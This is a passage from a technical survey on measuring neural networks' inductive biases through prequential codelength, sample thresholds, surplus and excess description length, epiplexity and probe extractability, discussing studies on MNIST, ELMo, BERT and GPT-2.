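The model still trains on the first m − 1 examples, but its losses on them don't count. With m = 85, the larger model scores higher, 28.9 to 11.45. The 28.9 is probably an error, since it repeats the earlier number. If the model assumes the true noise standard deviation of 0.1, the sixteen points that count can't total more than 22.1. It is still credible that the larger model scores higher, because it predicts better at this stage.

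The larger model's poor start can also be fixed by changing its prior. When the researchers gave it a prior under which high frequencies tend to be weak, as they were in the true curve, it predicted well from the beginning. The high early losses were therefore an accurate sign that the original prior matched the curve badly.

Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 network architectures on image data and found that the marginal likelihood could be negatively correlated with test accuracy. The sign of the correlation depended on the width of the prior, which hardly affected accuracy. They estimated the marginal likelihood from the shape of the loss around one set of trained weights, which introduces its own errors, so the result is weak evidence about codelengths computed by summing prediction losses.

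The objection is more serious when choosing a network to deploy than when studying inductive bias. The choice depends on performance after training, and early losses can be a misleading guide to that. Inductive bias concerns what the learner does with little evidence, and early losses measure much of this behavior.

An experiment by Bornschein and colleagues shows the benefit of keeping the early examples. They overlaid three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of each image and labeled the image with the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks that received all three channels did about as well on held-out data as networks that received only red. The codelength was about 300 nats shorter for red alone, and the difference arose mainly in the first 2,000 examples. Dropping those examples would have hidden the extra codelength from learning to ignore the other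 two channels.

Bornschein and colleagues convert the 300 nats into odds of e³⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the red-only model. The conversion treats each complete learner, including its training procedure, as a hypothesis about the data. The losses were almost equal by the end, so the odds don't mean that the red-only network will predict better from then on.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's codelengths are already conditional on the ambiguous examples. Conditioning on some of the disambiguating examples as well would remove the bias under ambiguity and leave only the later learning. The choice of m then determines what is measured, and if m is close to n, the measure is nearly an ordinary held-out loss. Plotting the running total avoids having to choose m, because readers can see where each rule's codelength accumulates.

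### Separating learned structure from noise

A different problem arises late in the sum, where noise in the outputs keeps adding to the codelength after learning has stopped. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the total into a structural part and a random part. It uses the shortest two-part description of the data within a fixed amount of computation, which consists of a program and the data encoded with that program's predictions. Epiplexity, the structural part, is the length of the program. Time-bounded entropy, the random part, is the expected length of the encoded data.

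No one can search all such programs, so Finzi and colleagues use trained networks. Their simpler estimate takes the single-pass codelength and subtracts the codelength of the same data under the final network:

$$S_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \big[ -\ln P_i(Z_i) + \ln P_M(Z_i) \big]$$

Here $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on item $Z_i$, and $P_M$ is the final network. If the losses on five batches are 3.0, 2.0, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.0 nats, the codelength is their sum, 8.5 nats. If the final network has a loss of 1.0 on each batch, 5.0 of those nats count as random and the other 3.5 as structure. The estimate of structure is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

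Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this subtraction is a heuristic. Each codelength is an upper bound on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper bounds isn't itself a bound. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

Their alternative, requential coding, does provide an explicit code for the trained network. It uses a teacher, usually a series of saved versions of a network trained on the real data. The sender and receiver each have a copy of a second network, the student. At each step, the sender transmits a random sample of text or symbols generated by the teacher, and both copies of the student train on it. By the end, the receiver has the trained student without receiving the real data.

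Sending a sample from the teacher takes a shorter code than sending a particular symbol, because any typical sample will do. With suitable shared randomness, the codelength of a sample is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, plus a small overhead. Suppose the teacher gives two symbols probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. A particular symbol then takes 0.69 nats to send, while a sample takes about 0.37 plus the overhead. Once the student matches the teacher, a sample takes only the overhead, but a particular symbol still takes 0.33 nats on average because the teacher's symbols are random.

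Finzi and colleagues compared the prequential and requential estimates on four groups of data sets. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, so its absolute value is a poor guide to how much a network has learned. The two correlated well, particularly within each group, but the researchers warn that they may not on other data. Requential coding typically takes two to ten times as long because the teacher has to generate samples throughout training. The researchers recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings, especially when a loss curve already exists.

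Epiplexity doesn't measure how easily a network learns a rule, because a low value can mean either that the network learned the rule almost at once or that it never learned it. Both cases occurred in an experiment with cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells that change at each step by a fixed local rule. Networks had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. The loss fell quickly to its final level under rule 15, did not fall under rule 30, and kept falling throughout training under rule 54. Estimated epiplexity was low for rules 15 and 30 and high for rule 54. The final loss distinguishes the two cases of low epiplexity, since it was low for rule 15 and high for rule 30.

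All three rules are deterministic, so a learner with unlimited computation would end with no loss. The data from rule 30 counts as random only to the extent that the network failed to learn it with the computation it had. In a single pass, the hypothetical modular-addition learner would also show a flat loss curve and almost no estimated structure, even though 100,000 steps on 4,000 examples would have been enough for it to learn the rule.

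## How many examples a learner needs to reach a threshold

A codelength covers a set number of outputs, and adding more can change which of two rules has the shorter code. Whitney and colleagues met this problem when they compared representations of data. They trained probes to predict the same labels from different representations and treated each representation and its probe as one learner. To find which learner needs the least data, they fixed a target loss and measured how many examples each learner needs to reach it. The same method works when the learner stays fixed and the rule changes.

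### Four measures from one curve

The loss-data curve plots L(n), a learner's expected held-out loss after training on n examples. Each point is an average over training runs on different random sets of that size. Four measures come from this one curve:

| Measure | Formula | On the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | $L(n)$ | Height at n (a vertical slice) |
| Codelength | $\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} L(i)$ | Area under the curve up to n |
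| Sample threshold | $\min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}$ | First n at which the curve reaches the level ε (a horizontal slice) |
| Surplus description length | $\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \max(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon)$ | Area between the curve and the level ε |

Whitney and colleagues start both sums at 1, which leaves out the untrained learner. Starting at 0 matches the prequential code, which encodes the first output using the untrained learner's prediction.

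They also give a version of surplus description length that subtracts the unavoidable loss H instead of ε. It adds up D, the extra loss from errors in the learner's probabilities, over all training sizes. Since H is usually unknown, they recommend choosing an ε at or above H.

Other researchers compare representations by their mutual information with the labels, which depends only on the lowest loss possible with unlimited data. Whitney and colleagues object that this ignores how hard that loss is to reach. For example, an intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plan, but breaking the encryption may take an enormous amount of computation. Also, no representation can have higher mutual information with the labels than the raw data does.

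### Two rules whose curves cross

Suppose a learner has these expected losses, in nats, on successive outputs of two rules:

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rule B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The learner improves on A immediately but soon stops, while it makes no progress on B at first and then learns it almost perfectly. After eight outputs, A has the shorter codelength, at 2.45 nats against 2.88 for B. B's codelength is shorter from the eleventh output onward, starting at 2.91 nats against 3.05 for A. B's held-out loss is already lower than A's from the sixth output. The codelengths take longer to switch order because B's is 0.95 nats longer by the fifth output, and the gap then shrinks by at most 0.19 nats per output.

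The other two measures don't depend on where the data happen to end, as long as there are enough of them:

| ε | Examples needed, A | Examples needed, B | Surplus, A | Surplus, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.85 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | Never | 5 | No limit | 2.30 |

The learner has trained on two examples when it predicts the third output, which has a loss of 0.30 under A, so the threshold is 2. At ε = 0.2 the sample thresholds are equal, but the surplus still differs between the rules because it also depends on how high the loss was during training. The reversal remains, but it now depends on ε instead of n, since A is easier to learn to a loss of 0.3 and only B can be learned to a loss of 0.1.

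Two rules can also have the same codelength but very different thresholds. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner that starts with many equally likely rules and sees one example whose label only one of them predicts. With 1,024 rules, encoding that label takes ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats, and the label identifies the rule. A rule that takes ten binary labels to learn, at 0.693 nats each, has the same codelength but a threshold of ten examples instead of one. Donoway and colleagues conclude that one binary label can provide many bits, which is true of a very surprising label. They also claim that the mutual information between a label and the rule can exceed the label's entropy, which is impossible. The surprising label here has a probability of only 1/1,024, so the example provides about 0.01 bits when averaged over both labels.

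### Crossing curves in theory and on real data

In a theoretical example from Whitney and colleagues, each input is a string of d bits, and its label is the parity (odd or even) of a fixed subset of those bits. The example compares two representations of the input, the raw string and a noisy copy of the label that is wrong with probability α. A probe that uses the noisy copy is right with probability 1 − α from the start and never improves. A learner given the raw strings can identify the subset from d linearly independent examples.

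With d = 100 and α = 0.1, the noisy copy has a loss of 0.325 nats per label, and learning from the raw string takes a total of 100 × 0.693 = 69.3 nats. Held-out loss is lower for the raw string after about 100 examples, but codelength is lower only after about 213. The noisy copy meets the threshold without training if ε is above 0.325, and never meets it if ε is below 0.325. These figures assume that the learner knows α and can solve systems of linear equations. A network trained by gradient descent may need far more examples to learn a parity of many bits, if it learns it at all.

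The same thing happens with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained probes to classify MNIST digits from three representations: the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw pixels, and the eight-number summary of each digit inside a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

| | CIFAR-10 network | Raw pixels | VAE |
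|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss, n = 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Codelength, n = 60 | 122.8 | 147.3 | 93.8 |
| Held-out loss, n = 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Codelength, n = 31,936 | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Sample threshold, ε = 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | Above 31,936 |
| Surplus, ε = 0.1 | 261 | 1,837 | Above 1,705 |

With 60 examples, the VAE has the shortest codelength, although no probe has come close to a loss of 0.1. The probe on raw pixels does worse than giving all ten digits equal probability, which would take 138 nats. With 31,936 examples, the CIFAR-10 network has the shortest codelength by a wide margin.

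At the larger size, the VAE still has a shorter codelength than raw pixels, but only raw pixels reach the threshold loss of 0.1. The codelength ranking lags behind the loss ranking, as in the crossing example. The VAE's code is about 103 nats shorter, but its loss is about 0.03 nats per label higher, so raw pixels would have the shorter code after roughly 3,400 more examples if the losses stayed the same. The VAE's surplus is also lower so far, and would exceed that of raw pixels after about 4,400 more examples.

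Raw pixels only just pass the threshold, so their lead over the VAE depends on the choice of ε. With ε = 0.15, both would have passed, and the VAE might have passed first. The reported sample counts are also imprecise, because Whitney and colleagues measured the curve at 20 training-set sizes, each about 57% larger than the last, and reported the first size at which the loss was below ε. Raw pixels could therefore need anywhere between about 20,400 and 31,936 examples.

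The same comparison was repeated on the three layers of ELMo, an older language model that turns each word into a vector, using probes that predicted parts of speech. With 461 examples, the lowest layer had the shortest codelength, at 885, against 1,009 for the middle layer and 1,018 for the top. With 474,838 examples, the middle layer had the shortest, at 52,649, against 65,469 for the top and 92,403 for the lowest. The middle layer reached a loss of 0.1 after 237,967 examples and the top layer after 474,838, but the lowest never reached it. Codelength on the larger set therefore ranks the layers in the same order as the number of examples needed to reach the threshold.

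The published surplus values for 461 examples are hard to reconcile with these codelengths. If every loss is above 0.1, the surplus should equal the codelength minus 0.1 per example, as it does for MNIST. For ELMo, the published surplus is 360 to 435 lower than that, so the rankings are safer to use than the exact values.

### Thresholds as evidence of a bias

These experiments varied the representation. In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) instead gave an LSTM a bias on purpose and checked for it by counting how many examples the LSTM needed to reach a threshold.

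The artificial languages divide strings of sounds into syllables under four constraints: begin each syllable with a consonant, don't end one with a consonant, don't insert sounds, and don't delete them. Each language ranks the constraints differently, so "kep" might stay as it is, lose its last sound, or gain a vowel and become "ke.pa". Meta-learning on 20,000 such languages adjusted a network's initial weights so that it could learn a new language from few examples. After 100 examples of a new language, networks with these initial weights averaged 98.8% accuracy, compared with 6.5% for networks with random ones.

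This shows that the network learned faster, but a network that learned everything faster would get the same result. To isolate the bias, McCoy and colleagues compared languages that fit the intended bias with languages that don't. For each language, they found the smallest multiple of 100 training examples that gave at least 95% test accuracy, with no limit on training iterations. Each ratio below is the number of examples the network needed for languages without a property, divided by the number it needed for languages with that property.

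| Property | Meta-learned weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The same constraints as in meta-learning | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| One consistent ranking of the constraints | 97.1 | 3.6 |
| One consistent set of constraints, without a consistent ranking | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The random weights are an important control because a language with a different ranking for every pattern of consonants and vowels contains more to learn, so it should be harder for any network. The ratio of 3.6 with random weights is an estimate of how much harder. Meta-learning raised this ratio 27-fold. The effect for the third property was weak.

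The ratios for the meta-learned weights may be too low. Those networks were so accurate after 100 examples that many of the familiar languages probably scored the minimum of 100 even if 30 examples would have been enough. A finer scale would reduce the denominator and raise the ratios.

McCoy and colleagues also tested held-out behavior and found a limit that could not be seen from the ratios. Networks with meta-learned weights that trained on strings of up to four sounds did well on strings of five, a length that had occurred in meta-learning. When they trained on up to five sounds and were tested on six, accuracy was only 59%. The bias toward applying a pattern to longer strings therefore holds mainly within the lengths used in meta-learning.

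Sample counts can also reveal an architecture's bias. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) describes a task that convolutional networks learn from a constant number of examples, while fully connected networks need a number that grows at least as fast as the square of the input size. A wide enough fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional one can, so the gap can't come from a difference in what they can represent.

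A learner may need few examples to reach a threshold on a rule even if it strongly favored another rule at first. In the opening section's examples, one learner gave rule B's outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and another gave them 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99. With ε = 0.3, the second learner needs one example of B, while the first still hasn't reached the threshold after two. The first learner therefore looks more biased against B when measured by the threshold, but the second looks more biased when measured by codelength, with a gap between the rules of 4.60 nats compared with 1.85 for the first.

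### Choosing ε, and failing to reach it

Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its held-out loss as ε. For a practical system, they would set ε according to the system's requirements. For example, an object detector might need to be right on 80% of frames.

Neither suggestion works directly for comparing rules. If two rules have different unavoidable losses, using one ε for both is unfair, and the learner may be unable to reach it for one of them. Setting ε a fixed amount above each rule's unavoidable loss would solve this, but requires knowing that loss. Deterministic rules have zero unavoidable loss, so any positive ε is reachable in principle.

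The choice of ε still affects the result. Donoway and colleagues describe a task made up of separate concepts, where the learner must see an example of each. If there are 50 equally common concepts, it takes about 225 random examples on average to see them all, but only about 111 to see 45 of them. A threshold that tolerates errors on a tenth of the concepts would therefore make the task look about twice as easy. Reporting the number of examples needed at several values of ε, or the whole curve, shows whether a ranking depends on ε.

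If the loss never reaches ε, the result is only a lower bound. Whitney and colleagues consider this an advantage over codelength, which ranks the representations even when none of them supports useful predictions yet. But two rules that both need "more than 60 examples" are as hard to compare as two rules with an FPA of zero. While every loss is above ε, surplus description length is the codelength minus nε, so it ranks the rules in the same order as codelength. It adds only a warning that the learner hasn't reached the chosen loss.

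Using the first crossing of a threshold ε also assumes that the loss stays below ε afterwards. If the loss rises above ε again, the first crossing is misleading and the surplus keeps growing. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested this kind of assumption with many types of learner on 265 tabular data sets. About 14% of the curves either rose significantly at some point or violated convexity, the pattern in which each further example helps less than the one before. For multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks), 27.9% of the curves did.

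These percentages overstate the problem for thresholds, because a curve can violate convexity without ever rising. In the crossing example, rule B's loss does this by staying flat and then dropping. Such a curve mainly makes it hard to predict from the first few points whether the learner will reach ε. Yan and colleagues also found that measuring too few sample sizes can hide irregularities, and they spaced their sizes about five times as densely as the ones used for MNIST.

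Whitney and colleagues provide statistical guarantees for their estimates, but these require many training runs. With ε = 0.1 and two rounds of search, 95% confidence in the threshold takes about 1,340 runs at every training-set size, each tested on one new example. Their experiments used four or eight runs per size, so the guarantees don't cover the published figures.

### The area above the final loss

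Two papers from 2026 avoid choosing ε by subtracting a loss that the trained network itself achieves. In January, Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL):

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[-\ln p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)\big] - n \, L_{\text{test}}$$

The first term is the codelength from the network's first pass through the data. L_test is the final network's average loss on a separate test set, after any further epochs.

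Donoway and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a pretrained model already has or teaches it a new one. They report that EDL per token falls steadily with more data when the model already has the ability and rises at first when the ability is new, but they leave the details to a companion paper. Training a model on a related skill beforehand reduced the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

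EDL is less suitable for comparing how easily a network learns two rules, because it measures each rule against that rule's own final loss. In the crossing example, the EDL after eight examples is 0.85 nats for A, whose loss has reached 0.20, and 2.80 nats for B, whose loss has reached 0.01. After two examples, the EDL is 0.50 nats for A and zero for B. B's EDL is zero because the learner hasn't learned anything about B yet, but a rule the learner already knew would also have an EDL of zero. Surplus description length avoids both problems by using the same loss threshold ε for both rules.

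The expected EDL can't be negative under certain conditions, mainly that no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Donoway and colleagues also state that random labels have an expected EDL of zero, since nothing learned from them helps on new examples. This holds if the final network still gives all labels equal probability. But if it has memorized the labels and makes confident errors on new inputs, L_test is higher than the loss from guessing and EDL is negative.

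EDL can also reflect slow training, because it combines a first pass with a network that may have trained for much longer. The made-up network from the previous section, which learns modular addition only after 100,000 steps, has a codelength of about 18,300 nats for its first pass through 4,000 entries. Its final test loss is close to zero, so its EDL is also about 18,300 nats. If training had stopped after one pass, its EDL would have been close to zero.

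*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, which Yang and colleagues published in October, subtracts the final network's loss on its own training data from the codelength. The paper calls the result the prequential regret and computes it from blocks of data, without a separate test set. Finzi and colleagues use the same subtraction to estimate structure, and Marty and colleagues use it to split a codelength into a part for the model and a part for the data. The choice of baseline matters most when a network memorizes. For 1,000 random labels from ten classes, a network that predicts at chance at first and memorizes the labels later has a regret of about 2,300 nats, while its EDL is zero or less. Regret includes the memorized labels as information in the network, and EDL excludes them because they don't help predict new examples.

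Earlier researchers had argued informally that a prequential code must contain a description of the trained network, since the receiver can rebuild the network from the code. Yang and colleagues define the description length of the weights as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the labels, when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary as they would in new samples of the data. They then prove a version of the informal claim, showing that under one condition the expected regret is at least as large as this description length.

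The condition requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as would someone who knows the inputs and the final weights and works backward to the labels. Yang and colleagues note that it fails for networks that underfit and for networks that memorize so strongly that the weights identify the labels. They can't check the condition directly for real networks.

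For rules like counting or doubling, the theorem adds little. The inputs determine the labels, so the second probability is 1, and the condition holds only if the training loss is exactly zero. The description length is also zero, because the labels have no variation that the weights could store. If a coin flip chose between two rules before each data set, the description length could be at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats, however complicated the rules were, and it would measure how well the weights identify the rule, not how hard the rule is to learn.

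Yang and colleagues also tested whether regret predicts the generalization gap, the difference between a network's loss or error on new data and on its training data. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92 for both loss and error. The closest alternative, an estimate of the information that the weights contain about the training set, had correlations of 0.25 and 0.08, which they took from an earlier paper that used the same range of settings. On CIFAR-100, the correlations for 99 networks were similarly strong. Three of those networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. All three had underfit, with training accuracy below 25%.

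A high correlation between regret and the gap in loss follows partly from their definitions. Regret divided by n is the average height of the loss-data curve up to n, minus the final training loss. The gap in loss is the curve's height at n, minus the same training loss. When blocks grow geometrically, networks trained on a large share of the data encode most of the labels, so the two heights are often close. A better test would be whether regret predicts the gap more accurately than does the last block's loss minus the training loss, a measure that also needs no separate test set.

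## Probe extractability and the features a fine-tuned model uses

Whitney and colleagues compared representations by the codelength of a probe. The formula is the same as for a full network, but the learner is the small probe and its input is the representation that a larger, frozen network produces:

$$L_{\text{probe}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_{i-1}\big(y_i \mid h(x_i)\big)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the frozen network's representation of input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the value of some feature of that input, and $q_{i-1}$ is the probe after training on the first $i-1$ pairs. The procedure trains only the probe, so the result doesn't directly show which features the network would use after further training.

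Probes can recover who did what to whom from the representations of BERT, a pretrained language model, with over 90% accuracy. But after researchers fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on a specific task) to judge whether one sentence implies another, it judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) start from this conflict and test whether codelengths can predict which features a fine-tuned model will use.

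### Why probe accuracy isn't enough

A large probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing, even if the representations have little structure related to the feature. Voita and Titov illustrate this with a control task that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The real task is to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe has to learn the tags word by word.

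Voita and Titov trained probes on about 950,000 words, using three layers of ELMo. The codelengths below are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control | Codelength, part of speech | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on parts of speech, but its codelength for the random tags is 75% longer. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probes, but codelength was shorter for parts of speech for all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by codelength stayed the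 same.

They conclude that accuracy is wrong at layer 0, but it may just measure something different from codelength. Layer 0 has one vector per word, which fully determines the word's random tag but can't show whether "walk" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Random tags are therefore more predictable than parts of speech from layer 0 once the probe has seen enough words, and codelength reflects how much data that takes. With far more text, the codelength order might reverse too, as it did for other representations in the previous section.

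Voita and Titov also computed a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and shortens the message by using less precision for weights where precision matters little. This method removes unneeded units during training. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for parts of speech, and to 214 and 137 for random tags. The variational and prequential codes agreed on large differences, but not always on small ones. For relation classification, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 (8.0 thousand bits against 8.4), while the prequential code was shorter for layer 2 (8.6 against 8.8). A stable ranking across probe sizes is therefore most credible when the codelengths are far apart.

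### A target feature and a spurious feature

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In each data set, a target feature always determines the correct label, and a spurious feature usually occurs with it. In the example below, the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. The last column adds a third rule that accepts a sentence only if it has both features.

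| Sentence | Features present | Target rule | Spurious rule | Rule requiring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | Both | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | Neither | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | Spurious only | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. | Target only | Accept | Reject | Accept only with both, so reject |

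If the training data contain only sentences with both features or neither, they fit the target rule and the spurious rule equally well. Sentences with only the spurious feature distinguish the two rules, and Lovering and colleagues added them to the training data in shares of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The initial set had 2,000 sentences, so 0.1% is about two. They then measured how often the fine-tuned model wrongly accepted new spurious-only sentences.

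The study covers 20 pairs of features based on three grammatical phenomena: subject-verb agreement, words like "ever" that need a negative context ("no girl ever played"), and the missing object in sentences such as "I know what you recognized". The spurious features include sentence length, verb tense and the presence of particular words. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained Transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and an LSTM that started from pretrained GloVe word vectors, with three seeds per setting.

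The relative extractability of each pair is the codelength of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to learn. The ratio depends on the model as well as on the features. In the simpler version of the task, when the spurious feature was agreement with the nearest noun, BERT's codelengths were 113 bits for the target feature and 305 for the spurious one, a ratio of 2.7. GPT-2's were 463 and 348 bits, a ratio of 0.75.

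### A probe that isn't frozen

Lovering and colleagues computed these codelengths by training the whole pretrained network, with no weights frozen, although they describe their measure as probing. The codelength therefore measures how easily fine-tuning can teach the network one feature in isolation. This use of codelength is closer to Kharitonov and Chaabouni's than to Voita and Titov's.

Measuring extractability by training the model itself, rather than a probe on its frozen representations, makes a relationship with behavior more likely. To estimate the codelength of the target feature in English sentences, the researchers trained the model to separate sentences with both the target and spurious features from sentences with only the spurious one. A fine-tuned model has to make the same distinction to avoid errors on spurious-only sentences, so a model that learns it from few examples in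 the first task should also need few in the second. The comparison is more informative when the fine-tuning data contain no spurious-only sentences, because the model then has no reason to learn the distinction. A frozen probe might have predicted the behavior less well, since fine-tuning can make a feature easier to extract than it was before.

### How well codelength predicted behavior

For each model and pair of features, Lovering and colleagues averaged the F-score over all seven shares of spurious-only sentences. The F-score combines two kinds of classification error. They also recorded the evidence needed, which is the smallest share at which the F-score was above 0.99. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, with an asterisk for statistical significance. If easier target features need less evidence, the correlations in the last column should be negative.

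| Model | Target codelength and F-score | Spurious codelength and F-score | Ratio and F-score | Ratio and evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72* | 0.65* | 0.79* | −0.79* |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80* | 0.83* | −0.71* |
| T5 | −0.91* | 0.04 | 0.57* | −0.55* |
| GPT-2 | −0.56* | 0.55* | 0.73* | −0.29 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.48 |

For the four Transformers, a higher ratio went with better performance. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the ratio usually predicts behavior better than either codelength alone. T5 is a clear exception, with a correlation of −0.91 for the target feature's codelength and only 0.57 for the ratio. For RoBERTa, the ratio is hardly a better predictor than the spurious feature's codelength.

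Probe accuracy had no predictive power in this study because the Transformers could learn almost every feature in isolation, which put all the accuracies near the maximum. Codelength still differed between features, just as it differed between rules on the four ambiguous tasks when the fraction of perfect agreement was zero for every rule.

Averaging over the seven shares of spurious-only training sentences hides how the relationship changes with the share. In the published curves, models often used the target feature without any such sentences if it was much easier to learn than the spurious one. As the target feature becomes harder to learn relative to the spurious one, models need a larger share. Each of the four Transformers eventually exceeded an F-score of 0.99 on all 20 pairs, which leaves little for codelength to predict when the share is large. The LSTM learned only 11 pairs and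 needed a share of 50% for most of those, so there is little variation for a correlation to explain.

Only a few shares were tested, so the evidence needed is also a coarse measure, and many pairs must be tied on it. This may partly explain why the correlation for GPT-2 is weak. The 20 pairs are variations on three grammatical phenomena, so they aren't independent observations, which is a further problem for the significance tests.

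RoBERTa's codelengths are hard to believe as absolute values. They range from 8 to 21 bits for target features, compared with 93 to 443 for BERT, and encoding only eight binary labels by guessing at even odds would already take 8 bits. Rank correlations within one model don't depend on the scale, but the values are unreliable for comparing RoBERTa with the other models.

### Dropping one feature without adopting the other

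A model that correctly rejects spurious-only sentences may still not follow the target rule, because a rule requiring both features would also reject them and fits all the training data. Target-only sentences are needed to distinguish the two rules, but Lovering and colleagues left them out of their English tests because they are often difficult or impossible to construct. For example, a sentence in which "ever" is grammatical generally needs a word like "no", which was one of the spurious features.

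An artificial task, in which an LSTM classified sequences of ten numbers, made it possible to construct target-only examples. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, and the target features ranged from the presence of a 1 to matching first and last numbers. When the target was the presence of a 1, the LSTM made no errors on spurious-only examples even when they made up just 0.1% of the training data. With harder targets, it eventually did well on examples with both features but not always on target-only ones.

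Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) had studied almost the same task in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, also measuring difficulty by prequential codelength. They trained 1,191 networks with different numbers of spurious-only and target-only examples. Adding spurious-only examples improved accuracy on new spurious-only inputs but did not significantly change accuracy on target-only inputs. When the target feature was a pair of identical neighboring numbers, the networks could stop using the spurious feature without properly adopting the target, even when spurious-only examples were as common as examples with both features.

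The two studies rank the hardest features differently. Jha and colleagues report about 120,000 bits for matching first and last numbers and 250,000 for identical neighbors, while Lovering and colleagues later report 398,000 and 242,000. Both studies used a one-layer LSTM and 200,000 examples, but differed in details such as the activation function and the examples used to measure codelength. Random guessing would take one bit per example, or 200,000 bits, so three of these four codelengths are worse than guessing. Lovering and colleagues attribute their long codes to overfitting in the early blocks. The ranking of the hardest features may therefore partly reflect how confidently the networks made early mistakes.

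### Reinforcement learning in place of labels

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews. The features were small changes to the opening, such as an added symbol. If the opening had the target feature, the reward was higher for positive text, and otherwise it was higher for negative text. Another model scored how positive each text was.

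| Target feature | Spurious feature | Codelength ratio | Share of spurious-only openings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The article "a" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after the hash when both occur | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, before the hash when both occur | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
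| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

The last column shows how much evidence GPT-2 needed to earn a high reward on spurious-only openings. For the three tasks where it needed any, the ranking by evidence is the same as the ranking by codelength ratio.

Cruz and colleagues also separately analyzed training without spurious-only openings, which allows a direct comparison of codelength with behavior under ambiguity. Average reward on spurious-only and target-only openings rose with the codelength ratio. They call the correlations statistically significant but give no coefficients. The evidence is weaker than six independent tasks would provide, because the first and last rows use the same two features in swapped roles, and the two dollar-sign tasks differ only in the order of the symbols.

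Adding spurious-only openings to the training data raised GPT-2's reward on target-only openings in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks it didn't lead the model to the target rule. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned to treat the kinds of openings seen in training as separate cases. In the task where the target feature was an even number of spaces, large shares of spurious-only openings also lowered the reward on openings with both features. GPT-2 may have learned to always write negative text, which would earn a high reward on spurious-only openings without using the target feature.

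The researchers excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward on openings with neither feature. They consider this normal practice, but it means the results describe only successful training runs. In a second setup, which rewarded toxic or non-toxic text, they found the same overall pattern across four tasks with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42.

### Reading features before training

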